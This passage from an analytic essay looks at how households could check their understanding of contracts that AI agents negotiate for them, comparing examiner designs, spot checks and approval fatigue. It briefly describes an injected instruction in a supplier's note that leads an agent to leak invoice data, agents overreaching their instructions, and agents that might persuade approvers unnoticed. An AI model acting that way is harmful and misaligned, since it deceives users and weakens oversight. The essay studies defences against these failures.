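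Explanations can mislead people even when nobody is trying to persuade them. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. People relied on the model's answers more when it explained them, whether the answers were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. The first result matches the 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues that Lumbroso cites. The second suggests that an examiner should display the relevant contract clause next to each correction, so that an approver who hears "it ends after 24 months" can see that the renewal clause contradicts this.

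These experiments did not involve contracts, and the first two used AI systems whose job was to persuade. An agent that only explains terms may influence people much less. But a provider that rewards its agent for approvals is in effect rewarding persuasion, and the agent might start persuading people without the provider or the approver noticing.

### Three ways to separate the examiner from the deal

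A second AI system could write the questions directly from the contract, without seeing the agent's summary. In the example, it would ask about the renewal clause. Suppose each system misses an important term in one contract out of 20. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same term in at most one contract out of 400. If the second system also misses half of the terms the first one misses, which is plausible when both use the same underlying model, both will miss the same term in one contract out of 40. A second system from a different developer should therefore be safer than a second copy of the agent.

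This remedy costs little per contract because software can read a few pages in almost no time. However, the household would have to let another company see its contract, and somebody would have to decide what happens when the two systems disagree. A person could read the disputed clause, but that would delay the deal. The second system also couldn't ask about anything missing from the contract, such as the flat rate, unless it had the agent's log.

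A public list of questions for each type of contract would make it harder for an agent to avoid awkward subjects. HUD's questions are one precedent. California gives people considering a reverse mortgage a worksheet of five questions to take to their counselling session, starting with what happens to others in the home after the borrower dies or moves out. The FCA's *COBS 10 Annex 4* (2024) lists the topics that a cryptoasset test should cover, such as whether customers can easily sell and what protection they have if something goes wrong, but firms write the questions themselves.

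The main drawback is the work of writing and maintaining the lists. Energy, phone, insurance and rental contracts would each need their own list, updated as the products change. HUD's 2023 list, for example, includes a question about money set aside from the loan for taxes and insurance, which the lender's older-looking coaching sheet doesn't cover. A list will also miss any unusual term that an agent negotiates. The clearest advantage is that every provider would ask about the same subjects, so a regulator could compare how often approvers fail each question and how often they then reject the deal. The published accounts of reverse-mortgage counselling and cryptoasset tests lack these figures.

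Publishing the questions encourages coaching, as the model answers for reverse mortgages show. Coaching does less harm if the answers depend on the individual contract. People can't memorise the cost of leaving after month 10 without knowing what their own contract charges, and a sheet that teaches them how to work it out also helps them understand the contract, which is part of the check's purpose.

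The third remedy is to pay the examiner the same amount whatever the household decides. HUD's ban on payments from lenders partly achieves this, but the handbook also lets clients pay the counselling fee out of the loan. The agency is then presumably paid only if the loan goes ahead, which gives it a small financial interest in the client agreeing.

Independent human examiners cost more than the other remedies. At $20 a session, a household that uses 300 kWh a month would need nearly two months of its savings over the flat rate to cover the fee, and it would owe the fee even if it rejected the contract. An AI examiner would be far cheaper, but someone would still have to hire its operator. If the agent's provider does, the operator has a reason to be lenient, because the provider can easily replace an examiner that fails too many people. A regulator could assign the examiner instead, as Willis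 proposes for the auditors who would question bank customers, and charge providers for every contract checked, including those that households reject.

A neutral fee removes one reason for the examiner to favour a yes, but it doesn't make the examiner careful. The regulator could test how careful the examiner is by sending in people who pretend to misunderstand a term and counting how many the examiner passes.

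These remedies address different faults, so a cheap combination might work for the electricity contract. The public list would require questions on price, leaving early, renewal and refused offers. A separate system would fill in the figures from the contract and the agent's log, and its operator would earn the same fee whether or not the approver accepted the deal. The approver would then have to answer the question about renewal, whatever the agent's summary said. The question about refused offers would still depend on the agent's honesty, because if the agent left the flat rate out of its log, the system couldn't ask about it.

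## Can checks keep up with many machine-negotiated deals?

A household with one electricity contract to approve can spare a few minutes for a quiz. But because an agent can bargain at almost no cost, it may bring back many more deals than the household would have negotiated itself, each with its own summary and approval request.

### How many deals agents might make

The best count so far of machine-negotiated deals comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), which describes how the AI company had its Claude models buy and sell personal belongings for 69 of its employees over one week. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to sell and buy. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in ordinary language, without going back to anyone for approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

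Every deal had a buyer and a seller, so requiring both to approve would have meant 372 decisions, or about five per person. In Fink's trial of surgical consent, having patients repeat the information back added 2.6 minutes. At that rate, checking the staff's understanding before each approval would have taken 16 hours in total, for $4,000 worth of bicycles, ping-pong balls and other goods.

Anthropic also tested what people notice. It ran four copies of the market at once, and in two of them each person had an even chance of getting a smaller, weaker model as their agent. The stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12. The stronger model sold one broken folding bike for $65, and the weaker model sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

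People rated the two models' deals as equally fair (4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 is fair to both sides). Of the 28 people who had the weaker model in one market and the stronger in another, 17 preferred the stronger one's deals and 11 preferred the weaker one's. A split at least that uneven would happen about a third of the time if people couldn't tell the difference. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and Anthropic, which sells both models, had a commercial interest in finding that the better one bargains better. Still, the bike's owner could have answered every question about a $38 sale without suspecting that $65 was possible.

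One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. He would probably have noticed the duplicate by glancing at the deal, without a comprehension check.

Other experiments have used no people. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated markets with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. The customers' agents strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which made a fast reply worth 10 to 30 times as much as a better offer. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many the search returned, and longer lists of results made their choices worse. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that simulated agents sometimes overspent or made unreasonable deals. Newer models may do better, but an approver would want to know how many offers the agent had considered, which the contract doesn't record.

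These experiments don't show how many deals an ordinary household should expect. The number could be a handful a year if agents only replace the contracts people already sign. But an agent that renegotiated the price of electricity every hour would make 24 deals a day on that alone.

### What the checks would cost in time

If each check takes 2.6 minutes, checking 20 deals a day takes 52 minutes and checking 200 takes 8 hours 40 minutes. Nobody will check 200 deals a day, and few people will keep checking 20 for long.

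Many small deals don't justify a check anyway. For an approver who values their time at $20 an hour, a 2.6-minute check costs about 87 cents. If 5% of summaries mislead and the check catches every one, it is worthwhile only when a misunderstanding would cost more than about $17. In Anthropic's market, most buyers paid less than $17 in total. A check on the electricity contract is worth the time, because someone who thought $12 was the whole cost of leaving would lose $156 by leaving after month 10.

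The difficult cases are deals too large to ignore but too numerous to check, and small deals that add up to something large.

### What people do when asked to approve often

Software developers already face a version of this problem, because coding agents ask permission before they change files or run commands. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 93% approval rate for permission prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. That rate is hard to interpret, because if only one request in 100 is a bad idea, a perfectly careful user would approve 99%.

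Their own study gives a better idea of how people decide. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% believed they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but said that after many similar requests, "I stopped caring". The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so careful reading is probably less common than the survey found.

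However, about 77% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. A household might similarly read the one unusual deal in a list of 20 if it were flagged.

Some people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about coding agents and users' files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files, so even a careful user couldn't have made an informed choice.

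One remedy is to let people set rules in advance. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who had no software background. Each supervised a simulated day in which an agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the person had asked for. One group approved or rejected every action, and a second left the decisions to a reviewing model. The third chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

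The rules gave the weakest protection, blocking about 20 percentage points fewer of the overreaching actions than approving each action individually did. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the decisions came back to them during the day. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, users had personally approved 133. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the minutes spent setting them.

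Yan compared whole designs, so the study can't show why people with rules approved more. It does show that getting people to decide in advance is hard, even with only four categories. "Ask me" is a natural answer about a deal that doesn't exist yet, but it means an agent making 20 deals a day will ask for approval 20 times a day.

### Whether people understand what an agent did for them

People who leave work to an agent may understand the result less well. In a 2026 study by Balepur and colleagues, which Salerno and colleagues cite, students using coding agents completed more of their initial tasks but understood the code less well.

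Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, come closest to quizzing people about an agent's work at the moment of approval. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are allowed, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the report.

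Eighty volunteers each used one of four versions of the approval screen to judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The study also measured how well they understood the requests. The last column below is the median decision time multiplied by 200.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Comprehension | Median time | Time for 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 54 min |
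| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 78 min |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 129 min |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 111 min |

People who saw more information understood more and approved fewer unsafe requests. The extra gain from stating the combined effect, compared with showing the full log, is uncertain because the interval runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The study had only 20 people per screen, and Hossain and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance.

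Even with the best screen, participants approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, and making 200 decisions with it would take nearly two hours. Nobody had to pass the comprehension questions before approving, so the experiment shows the effect of a better screen but not whether a quiz would add anything. Each participant also made just 12 decisions in about 20 minutes, too few to produce the fatigue that the developers describe.

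### Predicting the result before seeing it

Approvers could also commit to a judgment before they see what the agent has done. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, suggests that reviewers could give their own answer before the agent's appears, or name the failure they expect before seeing a test result. This is meant to counter anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own (*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, 2026).

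For the electricity contract, the system might say, "You used 500 kWh last July. What do you expect that month to cost under the new contract?" An approver who has noticed only the 24-cent price will say $120. The screen then shows $152, which gives the approver a reason to find out where the other $32 came from. The prediction should go to whoever runs the check and not to the agent, which could otherwise tailor its explanation to what the approver already believes. Rosenberg and colleagues drafted a confirmation protocol that might help, since it lets a person supply information that the agent never sees.

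As supporting evidence, Jarmak cites a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which 199 people used interfaces that forced them to think at the point of decision. These interfaces reduced but did not eliminate overreliance on the AI, whereas explanations had not reduced it. People liked the most effective versions least, and the interfaces mainly helped those who enjoy effortful thinking. Jarmak reports no test with people approving an agent's actions, and warns that experienced reviewers may learn to type something meaningless to get past the question.

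Making a prediction also takes time, so it can improve a check without letting people do more checks. When there are many deals, somebody has to decide which ones not to check.

### One full check for each type of contract

A household could take a full check the first time its agent brings back each type of contract, and afterwards answer questions only about what has changed. Suppose the agent makes 20 deals a day for 20 days, and the 400 deals fall into ten types. Checking every deal in full, at 2.6 minutes each, would take 17 hours 20 minutes. Checking only the first of each type would take 26 minutes. If one in five of the other 390 deals differs on a costly term, the household would also answer 78 questions about the differences. At 30 seconds each, those would take 39 minutes, bringing the total to 65 minutes, or a little over three minutes a day.

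This suits how people pay attention, because the question appears only when something is new. A household that already understands the exit fee still needs a question when the renewal clause changes, since practice on one term does little to help people understand another.

Software needs to compare each new contract with the one on which the household passed its check, not with the previous one. Suppose the agent renegotiates the electricity contract every month, and each time the supplier lowers the amount of electricity available at 24 cents by 10 kWh. For a household that uses 450 kWh, each change adds $1.60 to the monthly bill, which can seem too small to justify a question. After five months the threshold is 250 kWh, and the bill is $140 instead of the $132 that the approver calculated in the first check. Software that compares each contract only with the one before it would never report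 the $8 increase.

This method can miss changes in the household. If a daughter moves back home and the family starts using 500 kWh a month, an identical contract becomes a bad one, but no new term triggers a question. The approver may also forget, as participants in the Botswana tuberculosis trial seem to have done between quizzes, so the full check for each type would need repeating now and then.

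Software also has to decide which contracts count as the same type and which differences between them are costly. If it files a contract with an unusual penalty under "electricity, standard", the household won't see a question about the penalty.

### Checking a random few

Spot checks take even less time. The household approves most deals as usual and takes a full check on a few that a program picks at random. If each summary has a 5% chance of misleading the reader, about 20 of the 400 summaries will be misleading. This example assumes that a check on a misleading summary always reveals the problem.

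| Deals checked | Time | Chance of finding at least one misleading summary | Average number found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26 min | 40% | 0.5 |
| 20 | 52 min | 64% | 1 |
| 59 | 2 h 33 min | 95% | 3 |
| 400 | 17 h 20 min | Almost 100% | 20 |

The 64% is 1 − 0.95²⁰, the chance that at least one of 20 randomly chosen deals has a misleading summary. It assumes that a check reveals every misleading summary it covers. If checks reveal only 60% of them, the chance of finding at least one falls to 46%.

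If one of 20 checks finds a misleading summary, about 19 others remain among the deals nobody examined. Spot checks therefore protect the household mainly by leading to wider corrections. If the approver finds that a delivery contract's summary left out a minimum order, the provider should correct the system that wrote it and recheck every other delivery contract. If only the household learns of the mistake, the check fixes just that one deal.

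A household that checks its deals and finds no problem has only weak evidence that the summaries are reliable. If 14% of all summaries misled, a household that checked 20 deals would still find no problem about 5% of the time. A provider can get much stronger evidence by pooling results from thousands of households, or by testing its summaries on a panel before using them. Panel testing takes none of the household's time.

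A purely random sample also gives the two-year electricity contract the same one-in-20 chance of a check as an order for printer paper. It makes more sense to check every deal above a certain cost and sample the rest. The agent shouldn't choose the sample, or learn which deals are in it before it has written the summaries. Otherwise, it could summarize those deals carefully and neglect the others.

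Software could also direct the checks towards suspicious deals. If a program compared all 400 summaries with their contracts and flagged 80% of the misleading ones and 5% of the sound ones, people would have 16 misleading summaries and 19 sound ones to check, which would take 91 minutes. The same 35 checks on random deals would find fewer than two misleading summaries. Jarmak cites a 2025 study by Kale and colleagues in which sending selected cases to people raised the detection rate by about 15% over reviewing everything, when the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of harmless cases. That study was about AI agents that misbehave covertly, so the gain may be larger or smaller for contracts.

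If the program is sure a summary misleads, the provider should rewrite it instead of quizzing the household. Quizzes are a better use of the approver's time when the program can't tell whether a summary misleads. The four misleading summaries the program didn't flag would still get through, and only random checks on unflagged deals could show how many it had missed.

### Effects that no single deal shows

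Several deals can each be reasonable and still be a mistake together. In March, the household expects to use 300 kWh a month, passes its check on the electricity contract and accepts it. In June, the agent finds the air conditioner the household wanted at a good price, and the household passes a check on the price, delivery and warranty. The air conditioner uses 200 kWh a month, all of it above the 300 kWh threshold, so it costs $80 a month to run instead of the $48 someone would expect at 24 cents per kWh. The July bill is $152. It would have been $140 at the flat rate the agent refused in March.

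Neither check was at fault, since the first deal didn't cover the air conditioner and the second didn't cover the electricity price. Someone needed to ask what July would cost under both deals.

Commitments also accumulate. Suppose the household has three contracts with 14 months left on each, and the fee for leaving early is $12 per remaining month for electricity, $20 for broadband and $25 for the burglar alarm. The fees come to $168, $280 and $350. The household might accept each fee on its own, but if it moved house and had to end all three contracts, it would owe $798.

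Asking people about every combination of deals is impractical, since 20 deals make 190 pairs and 400 make 79,800. But software can add up totals, and the household can choose which ones it cares about. For most people, three totals would cover a lot: what they have to pay each month, what it would cost to cancel every deal, and the highest bill they could face in one month. Asking about each total once a month would take a few minutes, however many deals the agent had made.

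Software can also enforce a limit on a total without asking anyone. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks how an agent's earlier steps feed into the next one and compares the result with what the user allowed. It caught 89.2% of 120 violations, and when it could block actions, it reduced the share of unsafe effects one agent carried out from 43.3% to 5.0%. If the household had set a $500 limit on the total cost of leaving its contracts, a similar monitor could have stopped the agent from ending the burglar alarm contract, because leaving the other two already cost $448.

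This works only for limits that someone has set and deals recorded in the software. It would miss a phone contract that a teenager signed alone, or one that another company's agent negotiated. A single sentence stating the combined effect may also not be enough when the harm depends on four or five deals together. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers who saw such a sentence approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests, the same number as those who read the full log, though both groups were small.

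Questions about totals also don't test whether the approver understands any particular contract. A household could know that leaving all its contracts would cost $798 but not know that the electricity contract renews automatically unless it cancels a month ahead.

### What an AI examiner can take over

In Fink's trial, the 2.6 extra minutes took up both the doctor's and the patient's time. An AI examiner would replace the doctor, which would be a large saving for a hospital and make it affordable to offer checks to millions of households. But the approver would still have to listen, explain and answer, and could do only one check at a time, however many examiners a provider ran. At 2.6 minutes each, 20 checks a day would still take the approver 52 minutes.

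The AI system can save the approver time only by reducing what reaches them, for example by comparing contracts, choosing which deals to check or adding up totals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) starts from the view that people can't approve every action as agents take on longer, more complex tasks. It recommends human decisions at set points, depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. It also recommends batch reviews of actions, AI help with oversight and fewer approvals for agents that prove reliable.

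A household that has approved 300 deals in a row may be satisfied with its agent, or it may have stopped reading, so a provider should be careful about counting those approvals as proof. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a sign of what the user wants, for the same reason. Spot-check results would be better evidence.

When software settles most of a household's deals, the household understands the few it examines and accepts the rest on trust. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes the extreme version of this, in which a person decides before the agent starts what its rules and limits are and when it should ask for help, instead of supervising each action. The comprehension check can then test whether the person understands those limits.

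Limits are easy to misunderstand too. Suppose a household lets its agent accept any contract costing under $30 a month. A good question would be, "What is the most you could end up paying each month?" Someone who answers $30 hasn't noticed that the rule sets no maximum number of contracts. The agent could sign ten at $29 without exceeding its authority, and the household would owe $290 a month. Adding a limit on total monthly spending fixes this, and the household needs to pass such a check only when it sets or changes a limit. But most of the rules Yan's participants wrote were "ask", and a household that prefers to be asked about every deal is back to 52 minutes a day.
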